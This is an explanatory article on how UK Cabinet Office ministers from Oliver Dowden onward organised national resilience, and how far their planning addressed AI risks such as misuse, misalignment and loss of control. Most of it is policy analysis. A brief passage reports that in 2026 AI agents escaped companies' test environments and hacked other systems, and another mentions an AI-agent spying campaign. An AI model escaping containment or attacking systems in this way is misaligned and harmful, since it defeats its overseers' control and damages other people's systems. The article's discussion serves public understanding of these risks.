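# UK ministers for national resilience and AI: Oliver Dowden, Pat McFadden and their successors

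## Which minister answers for national resilience, and what can that minister do?

The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the UK government, is responsible for national resilience, the country's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from emergencies such as pandemics, floods and cyber-attacks. One senior minister leads this work, and since 2022 that has usually been the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. Oliver Dowden held the post under the Conservatives, followed by Pat McFadden under Labour and then McFadden's successors. Over the same years, ministers began to treat artificial intelligence as a possible source of emergencies. In July 2026, the Prime Minister moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, into the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

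### The post and its holders

The Chancellor's formal duty is to the Duchy of Lancaster, an estate belonging to the Sovereign, and is unrelated to emergencies. The Duchy describes the Chancellor as responsible for running the estate, though a council handles much of the asset management. The Chancellor answers for the estate's affairs to the King personally, not to Parliament. This role leaves plenty of spare time, so prime ministers give the Chancellor whatever other work they want a senior Cabinet colleague to do.

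Prime ministers can divide the lead on resilience between ministers or move it. In June 2015 Whitehouse, an official in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, advised on how to allocate it between the Chancellor and the Minister for the Cabinet Office (*Cabinet Office Ministers' Responsibilities for Resilience Issues*, 2015). Under Rishi Sunak it went to one minister, Dowden, who said in his *CyberUK speech* in Belfast in April 2023 that the Prime Minister had asked him to lead on economic security and national resilience. Two days after the government published the speech, he also became Deputy Prime Minister and kept the resilience lead. The Cabinet Office's *Deputy Prime Minister* page lists it as one of eleven items in his brief, alongside cyber security, honours and the oversight of major events.

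MPs have asked at least twice for a minister with a narrower job. In June 2023, one asked whether the Prime Minister would appoint a minister for pandemic and disaster preparedness. The Cabinet Office minister Jeremy Quin replied that Dowden already had oversight, according to *Disease Control and Emergencies* (2023), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. When the idea came up again in April 2025, Abena Oppong-Asare, a junior minister under McFadden, answered that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster had overall responsibility for resilience policy and that colleagues looked after it in their own departments (Parallel Parliament, *Emergencies*, 2025).

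Four people have been Chancellor since October 2022. The exact dates come from the official biographies of Dowden, McFadden, Jones and Haigh.

- Oliver Dowden: 25 October 2022 to 5 July 2024
- Pat McFadden: 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025
- Darren Jones: 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026
- Louise Haigh: since 20 July 2026

The list is slightly misleading about who does the work. The Cabinet Office's *Minister of State* page includes resilience and civil contingencies (the official term for emergencies) in the brief of a more junior minister. Dan Jarvis held that post from 2025, followed by Angela Eagle in 2026. Haigh's published duties include coordinating national security policy but do not mention resilience by name.

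### Two teams, a committee and a yearly statement

In September 2022, a few weeks before Dowden arrived, the Cabinet Office divided its emergency staff in two. The Resilience Directorate took on preparedness and risk reduction. The COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, took on the central government response to emergencies. In its first progress report on the new arrangements, the UK Government (2023) said that the split gave both tasks more stability and capacity. Planning needed this protection because a team that does both jobs will drop long-term work whenever there is an emergency.

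The COBR Unit was generally busy with immediate emergencies, which in 2023 included storms, major water outages, the failure of the air traffic flight planning system and the evacuation of more than 2,000 people from Sudan. Meanwhile, the Resilience Directorate reworked the way the government assesses risks and examined how well departments had prepared. The two teams have since merged again. In January 2026 Jarvis told an MP that a single COBR Directorate now covered the work of both, so that one director oversees every phase of an emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Emergencies*, 2026).

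Most of the minister's own tools date from the Resilience Framework, a strategy the government published on 19 December 2022. The accompanying announcement, UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience*, promised a Head of Resilience to set guidance and encourage departments to meet standards, and an annual statement to Parliament on the risks facing the country and the government's performance in dealing with them. It also announced a new sub-committee on resilience under the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers that the Prime Minister chairs. Dowden chaired the sub-committee and gave the first annual statement on 4 December 2023. In July 2024, after the change of government, the new Prime Minister set up a committee called the National Security Council (Resilience), again chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, according to a UK Government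 update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

The minister had staff, a committee and a fixed date in Parliament. The minister could also take some direct action, especially on cyber security. Dowden used the Belfast speech to launch GovAssure, a yearly check on every department's cyber defences, and to promise resilience targets for critical infrastructure. The minister had less room to act directly in most other emergencies, because someone else was responsible for them.

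### How the government handles a risk

The process begins with the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document on the most serious emergencies the country could face. The department or other public body that owns each risk judges how likely the emergency is and how much harm it would do. Scientists, intelligence agencies, the devolved administrations and outside experts contribute and challenge the result. The full assessment current in 2023 drew on 25,000 pieces of data.

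Owners write a reasonable worst-case scenario rather than trying to describe every form an emergency might take. This is the worst plausible version of the event once they have discounted highly unlikely variations. Planners use it to work out what the country would need in order to cope, such as hospital beds, spare equipment or legal powers, and it is not a prediction that the event will happen.

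The National Risk Register is the public version, which councils, businesses and charities can use for planning. The government published an edition with 89 risks on 3 August 2023 and said it had left out only a small amount of the classified material, for security or commercial reasons.

Under Whitehall's lead government department model, the department that runs a policy area in normal times must also plan for emergencies in that area, lead the response and manage the recovery. For example, the Home Office is responsible for fire, and the environment department, Defra, is responsible for water.

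Tamara Finkelstein, then Defra's most senior official, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in February 2024 that the department had chosen to protect against a one-in-500-year drought (*Government resilience*, 2024). A drought that bad has a 0.2% chance of happening in any given year, or about 5% over 25 years. Water companies base their plans and investment on that standard. Between 2019 and 2024 the water regulator, Ofwat, made £469 million available for work on new long-term sources of supply in England.

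The Cabinet Office has a limited role. Its Resilience Directorate compared departments' plans, staff, equipment and legal powers with a set of benchmarks, and drew lessons from a national exercise that simulated a power cut. Finkelstein told the Public Accounts Committee that the findings went to her executive committee, which then set up a resilience board to track improvements. The COBR Unit looked six months ahead for possible emergencies. In its December 2023 report, the government mentioned possible water shortages the following summer and named Defra as the department with the plans. The unit would have brought other departments together if a drought had grown too big for one department to handle. That threshold is high; Matthew Clarke, the head of the Resilience Directorate, told the same hearing that none of the ten named storms of the 2023–24 winter had needed a response from the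 COBR committee.

Funding is decided separately. Spending on drought competes with the government's other spending, and Finkelstein said that it all has to come together in a spending review, in which the Treasury settles departments' budgets. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster does not decide at any stage how much protection from drought the country should have.

An acute risk, such as drought, is a distinct event that would need an emergency response. Climate change is a chronic risk, a long-term problem that wears down the economy, society or security and can make acute risks worse, as it does by making drought more likely. The classified assessment and the register cover acute risks. In 2023 officials were building a separate analysis of chronic risks, and their examples included antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and artificial intelligence.

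Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer, thought this a mistake. In evidence published as the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *The UK's national security machinery* (2023), he said a business would want to see all its risks together because they affect one another. He also said the register does not count an overstretched NHS as a risk, though by his reckoning it relies on the NHS to reduce the impact of half to two-thirds of its emergencies. Kathy Oldham, the chief resilience officer for Greater Manchester, had a related worry that the assessment covers only the next two to five years, while decisions that prevent emergencies, such as where to build, need to take account of the period to 2035 or beyond. There is a case for the government's division, since it is hard to rehearse the response to a problem with no starting date. But it leaves chronic risks without the worst-case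 scenarios that gave risk owners something definite to prepare for.

### Can the centre make a department prepare?

On 4 December 2023, after the first annual statement, McFadden asked Dowden how he could be sure that the centre was "strong enough to enforce preparedness". McFadden was then in opposition, speaking for Labour on the Cabinet Office. He said that people always ask whether the departments or the centre drive a cross-departmental strategy, and that departments are traditionally strong in Whitehall. Parallel Parliament's *Risk and Resilience* (2023) records the exchange.

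Dowden replied that the lead department model had been in place for many years, including when McFadden was a minister. He said the new element was the resilience committee he chaired, "whose task is to hold those Departments to account". He did not say what the committee could do to a department that produced a poor plan or none. Quin had told the MP six months earlier that departments plan for risks and the Cabinet Office supports them in a "convening role", which was a more modest answer and probably a more accurate one.

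Clarke told the Public Accounts Committee that February that the sub-committee did take decisions, including some that involved money, and that comparing departments against benchmarks had shown where they were strong and where they needed to improve. Those comparisons give ministers grounds to question departments about their weaknesses. But ministers had not settled their risk appetite, meaning how much risk they would accept, across the 89 risks in the register. Clarke said the government did not have the resources to take each risk in turn, so it concentrated on capabilities that would help in many emergencies, such as working telecoms and hospitals. Roger Hargreaves, the director of the COBR Unit, added that no single figure could work, because the public tolerates a thousand road deaths a year far more readily than it would tolerate one terrorist attack that killed a thousand people.

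Hargreaves was right about the single figure, but that does not mean each risk can do without its own. Without one, a committee has trouble saying that a department has fallen short. Defra has set a clear standard for drought.

A week after the exchange in the Commons, three outsiders, Maude, Harris and Oldham, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. Their evidence bears on Dowden's claim about his committee, though none of them was responding to it. Lord Maude of Horsham had been Minister for the Cabinet Office for five years and had just reviewed the civil service for the government. He found ordinary Cabinet committees "quite sterile". He said junior ministers turned up because they had a gap in the diary and read out what their officials had given them. The minutes typically had no named individuals or deadlines, and the chair did not get to see them. Maude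 once asked civil servants why they had not carried out a decision by a committee co-chaired by two Cabinet ministers, and they told him, "We didn't think it was a very strong mandate."

Maude had occasionally attended the National Security Council and thought it worked better because ministers and officials sat and talked together. Dowden's sub-committee may have shared that advantage, but Maude's larger complaint, about money, still applied to it. The top official in each department accounts to Parliament for that department's spending, and so has a reason to guard its budget and little reason to pay into a shared one. The Treasury protects the arrangement, and Maude's terms of reference had forbidden him to examine it.

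Harris was more interested in rank. He told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the Head of Resilience reported to two bosses and was less senior than people had expected when the government created the post. A powerful minister could make up for that, and Dowden was Deputy Prime Minister. Harris warned that the next minister might have less influence, since ministers with the resilience job had not always been central figures in the government. On this view, the minister's authority comes from personal standing and does not pass automatically to a successor.

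Oldham said that a year after the Resilience Framework came out, it was still not clear how anyone would judge whether it was working. The government had promised a way to measure resilience but had not yet consulted her about it.

McFadden took over Dowden's job seven months after asking his question. In the same month, the Covid-19 Inquiry published its criticism of the lead department model, but the model remained in use. In April 2026, when an MP asked about plans for food, energy and health emergencies, Jarvis still referred to "Designated Lead Government Departments" in his answer (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026).

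## What did Dowden say about AI, and did his resilience work match it?

Dowden did not mention AI when he set out his resilience brief in Belfast in April 2023. He talked about ransomware, commercial spyware and a new set of Russian-aligned groups that were looking for ways into British infrastructure, and he announced an official alert about them. AI was already in the news. The month before, more than 1,000 technology experts, including Elon Musk, had called for a halt to new development. The day after Dowden spoke, City AM quoted the security minister's view of the technology in its headline, *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on artificial intelligence*.

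Five months later Dowden was warning the United Nations about human extinction. The resilience documents he was responsible for changed much less.

### The register of August 2023

In his foreword to the National Risk Register, Dowden mentioned the war in Ukraine, Covid-19 and climate change, and then AI, which he said brought "opportunities, but also a number of risks".

The opening chapters of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) discuss AI in two places, both under chronic risks. In the first, the government said AI was another risk it was examining, and that advances in AI had "a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were that AI "could cause an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation" and that the country could become less competitive if it handled the technology badly.

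The second passage is a short box that starts with the benefits of AI, such as faster progress in pharmaceuticals. It then mentions "a range of potential risks" and "uncertainty about its transformative impact" without listing the risks. The government said it would host a global summit on AI safety and set up a "central risk function" to identify and monitor the dangers.

Neither passage covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against or beyond human instructions and people cannot readily stop or correct it. AI also had no entry of its own among the register's 89 acute risks, so it had no public worst-case scenario and no score for likelihood or impact. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) lists AI, climate change and organised crime among the dangers the government left out.

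The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, gave the government's 2023 National Risk Register a generally friendly review but objected to its treatment of AI. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists AI first among its ten areas for improvement. CLTR pointed out that the register left AI out of the acute risks, even though the government had recognised that AI's effects were both acute and chronic. It said AI could worsen accidents, cyber-attacks and disinformation, all of which can cause sudden emergencies.

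The government's method offered a possible answer to the Centre's objection. The scenarios were meant to serve as a "cause-agnostic basis for planning", and the government did not try to list every cause of an emergency. A hospital that loses its computers needs much the same help whether or not the attacker used AI. This answers much of the objection, but it works less well for loss of control. Responders would then need to know who was running the system, who could switch it off and whether copies were running elsewhere. Someone following a plan for an ordinary cyber-attack would have little reason to find this out.

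Timing explains some of the gap. The government finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, around when ChatGPT came out. But officials wrote the AI passages in 2023, after the summit had been announced, so they could have said more.

Dowden said more within a fortnight, in an interview with The Times. He called AI "a total revolution that is coming" and thought it would move faster than the industrial revolution, according to STV News' *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'*. He worried about how people would use it, saying that terrorists might learn about dangerous materials and that "you can shortcut hacking by AI". He added that ministers should go by the evidence and be careful not to overstate such risks. AI News (2023) also reported his concern about democracies.

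### The speech to the United Nations

According to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023), Dowden led the British delegation to the UN General Assembly in September 2023 because Rishi Sunak did not attend, citing his diary. Dowden used his speech on 22 September to prepare for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host at Bletchley Park in November. The government's published text, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, contains his fullest argument about AI.

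Dowden began by saying that nobody knew the limits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. He said people were already misusing simpler tools, and mentioned teenage hackers, terrorists, deepfakes aimed at voters and states that suppressed their own people. He then asked his audience to consider "agentic" AI, which can act on its own to pursue a goal, in a form that "at once surpasses our collective intelligence, and defies our understanding". Many people argued, he said, that even the creators of this technology did not know how it worked and could not explain its actions or predict what it would do next. He said the main risks would "therefore come from misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives".

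Dowden did not define misuse, misadventure or misalignment. Misuse presumably means that someone deliberately does harm with AI, and misadventure that something goes wrong by accident. Misalignment usually means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, which is the most direct way to lose control of it. Dowden said the summit would consider "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves", as well as cyber-attacks and threats to biosecurity.

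To answer anyone who thought this was science fiction, Dowden quoted a statement from May 2023 that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Fortune (2023), hundreds of people signed, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose name was at the top of the list.

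The register fits awkwardly with that quotation. It has entries for nuclear miscalculation and a pandemic. Owen reported the pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. Seven weeks after publishing the register, Dowden told other governments that AI belonged alongside those two risks.

Dowden said that companies and countries were in a race, and that the companies' stated aim was superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every possible way. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide," he said, despite "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year". He said governments had usually written rules after a technology arrived, but would have to write rules for AI as it developed. They would also have to test the companies' systems, because "tech companies must not mark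 their own homework".

### Where the argument is weak

The word "therefore" is too strong. If nobody can predict what a system will do, it is natural to fear accidents and misalignment. Misuse is different, because a tool is most useful to a criminal when it works as expected. This matters for policy because governments can reduce misuse by controlling who has access to a model, but a misaligned model could be dangerous even in the hands of a careful company.

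Dowden also described the extinction statement as an "expert consensus". Its hundreds of signatures show that many informed people were worried, but not how many others disagreed. The one-sentence statement gives no probability or date and recommends no particular policy.

His remark about the tide is the weakest part of his argument. The companies developing AI need money, chips and electricity, and governments can restrict all three. Dowden was addressing 193 member states and went on to ask them for "a new form of multilateralism" to make AI safe. If states could agree on strict guardrails, he needed to explain why they could not also agree to slow down.

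People who wanted a pause could reply that Dowden had misdescribed their proposal. Signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so that safety rules could be developed. They wanted governments to step in if the companies would not agree. They saw the race itself as a reason to pause, since no company would want to stop alone. They could also cite Dowden's admission that regulation was "falling behind current advances", since rules that are already behind will not catch up if the technology keeps its pace.

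Dowden still had a point, because a pause would be hard to arrange. Every serious competitor, including China, would need to join, and there would have to be some way to check that they had stopped. No government took up the idea. But he presented this difficulty as though nobody could affect the speed of development at all.

Dowden's claims about testing were better supported. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up that year, had recruited the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and drew on the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Dowden said it was building the capacity for outside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things, and he wanted it to become permanent. In August the register had mentioned the same team, under an earlier name, only as a way to speed up AI's benefits.

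Dowden did not say what would happen if a model failed a test. A government that can test models but not delay their release depends on the company's goodwill, and he had just explained why competition would strain that goodwill. Britain was also not writing binding rules as the technology developed. Sunak's position that autumn, as quoted by the Institute for Government, was that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

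Dowden also told the Assembly that anyone who thought the Millennium Prize problems (famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize) could be solved, or who expected people to understand viruses fully one day, should expect frontier AI to help. He said it would "unlock at least some of those answers on an expedited timetable", and within our lifetimes. This forecast rests on the same premise as his warning, that the frontier was "not as far as we might assume". But a system that can solve hard mathematics problems would not necessarily escape control, so the forecast could come true without proving the warning right.

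### What he told audiences at home

In Riyadh, a month after New York, Dowden connected AI to his own job. He said in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the Future Investment Initiative* (2023) that the Prime Minister had tasked him with preparing the whole government for "shocks of all kinds". He added that, with AI and quantum computing, there was "a very real possibility that the world's next shock will be a tech shock".

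The measures Dowden offered were about economic security. He was reviewing export controls, looking at whether British investment abroad was leaking sensitive technology, and warning universities and start-ups about hostile states. These steps might keep a dangerous AI system away from an adversary, but they would do little about one that a friendly company had built and could not control.

On 15 November, two weeks after the summit, Dowden told a parliamentary inquiry into ransomware that "we are just at the foothills" of AI's effect on both attack and defence, and that he expected "a cat-and-mouse game" (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He had checked the agendas of the resilience committee he chaired and found that cyber security had featured in "pretty much every meeting". Lindy Cameron, who ran the National Cyber Security Centre, said her staff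 had used the summit to push for AI services that were secure by design. AI risks that fell under cyber security therefore had a committee, an expert agency and the minister's regular attention.

The first annual statement on resilience, the UK Government's *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement*, followed on 4 December. In it, Dowden pointed to the new emergency alert system, the reorganised Cabinet Office teams and more than £1.5 billion a year for biological security. In the foreword to the accompanying progress report, he listed "early examples of artificial intelligence being misused" among the year's troubles, alongside cyber-attacks and extreme weather. Misuse was the first of the three AI risks he had described in New York, and the foreword does not mention the other two.

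MPs did not press Dowden to go further on AI. McFadden, replying for Labour, said AI's development brought opportunities and challenges, then turned immediately to cyber attacks on the NHS and the British Library. Dowden answered him about cyber security. The Conservative MP Simon Fell then raised AI alongside fraud and disinformation, and asked how the government's planned resilience academy would help children protect themselves. Dowden told him that AI would "increase the threat landscape vis-à-vis cyber risks", and that he hoped to use it to reduce those risks too. According to Parallel Parliament, he finished by advising people to install updates on their mobile phones promptly. This was sensible advice, which he also gave to the ransomware inquiry, but it did not address AI's possible threat to humanity.

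The progress report treats AI as a chronic risk that can make acute risks worse. It also counts the summit, and the declaration governments signed there, as an example of "prevention rather than cure", alongside strategies on plant disease, semiconductors and terrorism. That is reasonable, since agreeing on the dangers and learning to test models are both forms of prevention. The report contains less about what the government would do if prevention failed. In exercises that year, the UK Government had rehearsed for a national power cut and a terrorist attack. A new Catastrophic Impact Programme was to examine the highest-impact risks in the classified assessment, but AI, as a chronic risk, fell outside it.

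The CLTR's *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) praised the summit and the new programme. It also asked the government to score chronic risks, enter them in a register and make clear who was accountable for risks that crossed departments. Without those steps, classing AI as a chronic risk did not oblige anyone to do much.

Dowden promised the Commons "new analyses and a programme of action" on chronic risks, to be published in 2024, according to the website StreetGuide's copy of the debate. He left office that July, and the analysis appeared under his successor.

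### AI as a way to save money

By early 2024 Dowden's main job on AI was to get the public sector to use it. He said in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, given at Imperial College London on 29 February, that the Prime Minister had asked him to make Britain a leader in public-sector adoption. He called AI "potentially" a "silver bullet" and cited an estimate from the think tank IPPR that it could save £24 billion a year.

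The Incubator for AI, a team of 30 that Dowden had set up the year before, was running ten pilots and would grow to 70 staff. One pilot looked for fraud and error in pharmacies, which cost taxpayers £1 billion a year. Another summarised responses to government consultations and might save up to £80 million a year. Dowden also announced a chatbot for the government's website.

A short passage in the speech covers the risks of bias, misinformation and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. Dowden's remedy was human oversight, with AI making suggestions and people making decisions. He did not return to the subject of systems that might escape such oversight.

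Dowden had also agreed with the Treasury that departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with his incubator. Every department had named a minister for AI, and he had asked them to meet regularly. These arrangements gave him the kind of hold over departments that McFadden had asked about in December, when Dowden could cite only a committee. They helped him make departments cooperate on adopting AI, but he announced nothing comparable to make them prepare for an AI emergency.

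AI then almost disappeared from his speeches on security. The Chatham House transcript of his prepared remarks on economic security that April covers investment, exports, semiconductors, quantum technology and university research, but does not mention AI. In May, in a speech on resilience at the London Defence Conference, he encouraged households to keep food, bottled water and torches. The summary in King's College London's *London Defence Conference* (2024) lists cyber-attacks, solar flares, power cuts and another pandemic as the crises he had in mind, and does not mention AI.

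### Why the warning did not reach the plans

The obvious explanation is that Dowden did not run AI policy, although he had presented it in New York. Michelle Donelan ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and she was the minister who answered MPs on AI governance in December 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). A month earlier, after the summit, the committee had questioned one of her officials and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the event.

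This explains some of the mismatch. The government responded to the loss-of-control warning through the summit and the Taskforce, and building a second team of AI experts in the Cabinet Office would have made little sense. The classified assessment may also have contained more than the public saw.

But the lead department model does not entirely excuse Dowden, because it was his job to ask departments what they had done about their risks. He could have told Donelan's department to write a worst-case scenario for loss of control and brought the result to his resilience committee. The public record shows no sign that he did. The AI passages in the register and the December documents cover misuse, disinformation, competitiveness and general uncertainty, but not misalignment, the most alarming of the three risks he described in New York.

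Labour's AI minister, Feryal Clark, later complained that the Conservatives had "spent far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios", in UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025). That may be a fair criticism of some of the speeches, but the planning documents gave such scenarios too little attention. If a minister believes experts are right to compare AI with nuclear war, a paragraph about misinformation and competitiveness is a weak response. It looks weaker since 2026, when AI agents got out of companies' test environments and hacked other systems.

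Dowden returned to the subject as a backbench MP in January 2026, during a debate on a cyber security bill. In *Oliver Warns of the Threat from Cyberattacks* (2026), he said the risk from agentic AI had reached "an inflection point" the previous November, when the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a large spying campaign run mostly by AI agents. He asked how ministers intended to keep up. He was again concerned about people using AI to attack.

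He also wanted the law to make ministers more accountable for cyber security. He feared that otherwise it would "slip further and further down Ministers' in-trays" as more pressing problems distracted them. He suggested ring-fencing each department's cyber budget so that nobody could move the money to short-term needs. When the ransomware inquiry asked him in 2023, he had declined to promise that protection for cyber spending in the government's new security fund.

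## What did McFadden change, and where did AI fit?

On 18 July 2024, two weeks after McFadden took office, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its first findings in *Module 1 Report* (2024). She concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", concentrating on influenza at the expense of other diseases. The next day, as McFadden responded to her findings in the Commons, a software failure at the security company CrowdStrike was disrupting airlines, banks and GP surgeries.

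In *Covid-19 Inquiry Module One*, McFadden told MPs that the outage was a reminder of the full range of risks the country faced. He announced that he would lead a review of national resilience and chair a Cabinet committee to oversee it.

The CrowdStrike failure was not an attack, as McFadden pointed out the following May. Airlines grounded flights because a company they trusted made a mistake. In July 2026 the government added a similar outage to the National Risk Register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. McFadden's warnings about AI, by contrast, were nearly all about enemies.

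### What the Inquiry asked for

Hallett made ten recommendations, and the UK Government (2025) replied to each one in January 2025. She wanted a single Cabinet-level committee, chaired by the Prime Minister or a deputy, for whole-system emergencies, which affect every part of government and society. The Cabinet Office would lead the preparations, check on other departments and take unsolved problems to the committee. The lead department model would no longer apply to emergencies on this scale. Parliament would also create an independent body to judge how ready the country was. According to Markson's (2025) Civil Service World article, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, she called that body her most important proposal.

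The government said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations, which overstated its agreement. It set up the committee and included the Health Secretary, as Hallett had asked, but McFadden chaired it and, unlike Dowden, he was not Deputy Prime Minister. The UK Government still marked this recommendation as closed in its July 2025 update.

The government kept the lead department model. McFadden told the Commons on 16 January 2025 that the centre of government had to lead in an emergency as large as a pandemic, but that the model "still has value" for "lower-scale emergencies" (Hansard, 2025). In the written response he presented that day, the government said it would also keep the model "for catastrophic risks", with a greater role for the Cabinet Office. MPs who had only heard the speech could reasonably have thought he had conceded more than the written response did.

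The government and Hallett disagreed about what a department needs in order to lead. The government stressed that the department that deals with an issue every day understands it best and already knows the people involved. Hallett emphasised the ability to work across government, because a single department had struggled to oversee and coordinate the rest. A pandemic response needs both, since health officials know about disease but do not run schools or borders.

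In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), dated 19 March, Hallett welcomed several improvements but said they had not fundamentally changed the central systems. She detected a tendency towards "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and found it unclear what the Cabinet Office's greater role would involve. McFadden replied on 4 April, in *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025), that the resilience review would deal with this and with independent scrutiny.

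By July, the Cabinet Office was jointly leading the work on each whole-system risk and co-chairing several risk boards with the responsible departments. It had written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it would take over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would focus on restoring supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else and sent the emergency alert. Departments would also have to explain in their annual reports how they were managing their risks.

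This was a better answer than Dowden had given in 2023, when McFadden asked him how the centre could enforce preparedness. The centre now had a seat on the boards where departments discussed their plans, though it still had no obvious way to penalise a department whose plan was bad.

The government did not create the independent body Hallett wanted, saying it could not outsource responsibility for its plans. Instead, it told the UK Resilience Academy, its new training centre, to convene expert panels, each chaired by someone from outside government. The panels would read documents, interview officials and recommend improvements. They may produce useful criticism, but they would be easier to ignore or discontinue than a body established in law. Markson also noticed that Hallett had wanted "red teams", groups who challenge official thinking, to come from outside the civil service, and that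 the government's reply did not mention outsiders.

### An arms race and a laboratory

McFadden set out his views on AI and security in two speeches to cyber-security audiences. In his *speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference* on 25 November 2024, he talked mostly about Russia, which he said had attacked Ukraine's electricity grid and mobile networks and was widening its targets to include NATO members. He named AI as the first of three areas where he wanted the allies to improve their defences.

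McFadden said that AI had immense potential but that its full impact was unknown, and that adversaries would not hesitate to use it. He gave the example of North Korea, which the United States had accused the year before of trying to use AI to develop malicious software faster and to scan for security gaps. It was the first time the United States had publicly accused a state of using AI to help its hacking. McFadden said others would follow, so the allies had to stay ahead in "this new AI arms race".

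Dowden had also talked about a race, in New York, but his included the companies building ever more capable systems, and he worried about what they might build. McFadden's race was between Britain's allies and its adversaries. Staying ahead is a sensible aim against a hacker, but it helps less if the technology itself is dangerous, because the leading country faces that danger first.

McFadden launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research at the University of Oxford, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. It would bring together experts from industry, universities and government to assess how AI affects national security.

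McFadden gave the second speech at CyberUK in Manchester on 7 May 2025, two years after Dowden set out his resilience brief at the same conference. Criminals had recently attacked Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. In the speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025) said the National Cyber Security Centre had received almost 2,000 reports of attacks in the previous year. Twelve were at the top end of severity, three times as many as the year before.

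He then released a declassified intelligence assessment and said its main finding was that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber-attacks in the coming years. His North Korean example suggests how this could happen. Attackers who write malicious software faster can make more attempts, and those who find weaknesses more easily can do more harm with each one. McFadden concluded that defences would hold only if they kept pace. He was warning about people using AI to attack, and did not discuss AI systems that might do harm without anyone telling them to.

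By then the laboratory had funded ten PhDs at Oxford, nine researchers at the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), and work at eight other universities. McFadden gave the laboratory another £7 million for the next financial year. He also announced a partnership with the technology company Cisco, which would run research challenges around the country and build a demonstrator in the North West.

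His description of the laboratory's purpose had changed slightly. In November he said it would assess the impact of AI on national security; in May he described the idea as research into how AI could protect national security. A laboratory can do both, but research into new defensive tools will not necessarily show how the underlying models could fail.

The speech also promoted the cyber security industry, as its title suggests. McFadden told the conference that the industry already brought in more than £13 billion in revenue and supported an estimated 67,000 jobs. He hoped Britain could protect the world's computer networks much as Lloyd's of London had insured its shipping. He said even the CrowdStrike outage had shown there was "a prize to be grasped".

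### The register and the action plan

McFadden published a new National Risk Register on 16 January 2025, the day of his statement on the Inquiry. The Business Continuity Institute's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) counts 89 risks in it, the same number as in Dowden's edition. AI remained a chronic risk. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis pointed him to the 2025 register, where AI was "referenced" as a chronic risk, and to the Chronic Risks Analysis, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

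However, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first to draw on a rolling assessment, which officials revise several times a year. The age of the underlying assessment partly excused omissions from Dowden's edition, but it was therefore a weaker excuse for omissions from this one.

The resilience review ended on 8 July 2025 with the Resilience Action Plan, in which the UK Government (2025) promised to measure the country's resilience continuously, help the whole of society prepare and strengthen the public services that respond to emergencies. The plan included £4.2 billion for flood defences, more than £1 billion for biosecurity centres and £370 million for telecoms security. The AI laboratory's £15.2 million is far smaller, but research costs less than flood defences, so the comparison proves little by itself.

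AI appears twice in the plan. A passage on biological security includes "AI-enabled scientific tools" among the technologies changing the threat, and a list of local projects includes one in Northumbria that would explore how AI could make communities more resilient. McFadden's foreword covers tariffs, cyber gangs, pandemics and bottled water, but not AI.

In one passage, the government said it had "few legislative means" to intervene quickly, without a company's consent, when the company's behaviour might cause an emergency. Energy was among the exceptions. The Cabinet Office would consider new powers in a review, due by 2027, of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergencies. The government was thinking of essential services and infrastructure, not AI, but the passage could matter a great deal in an AI emergency. The government might face the same difficulty if an AI company refused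 to withdraw a dangerous model.

McFadden did not mention AI when he presented the plan to the Commons. He described resilience as partly "deep strength", such as a good health service, and partly insurance, which nobody spends their whole income on. None of the 25 MPs who then questioned him mentioned AI either. Hansard (2025) records questions about flooding, food stocks, phone signals and whether young people's lack of grit was on the risk register.

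### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

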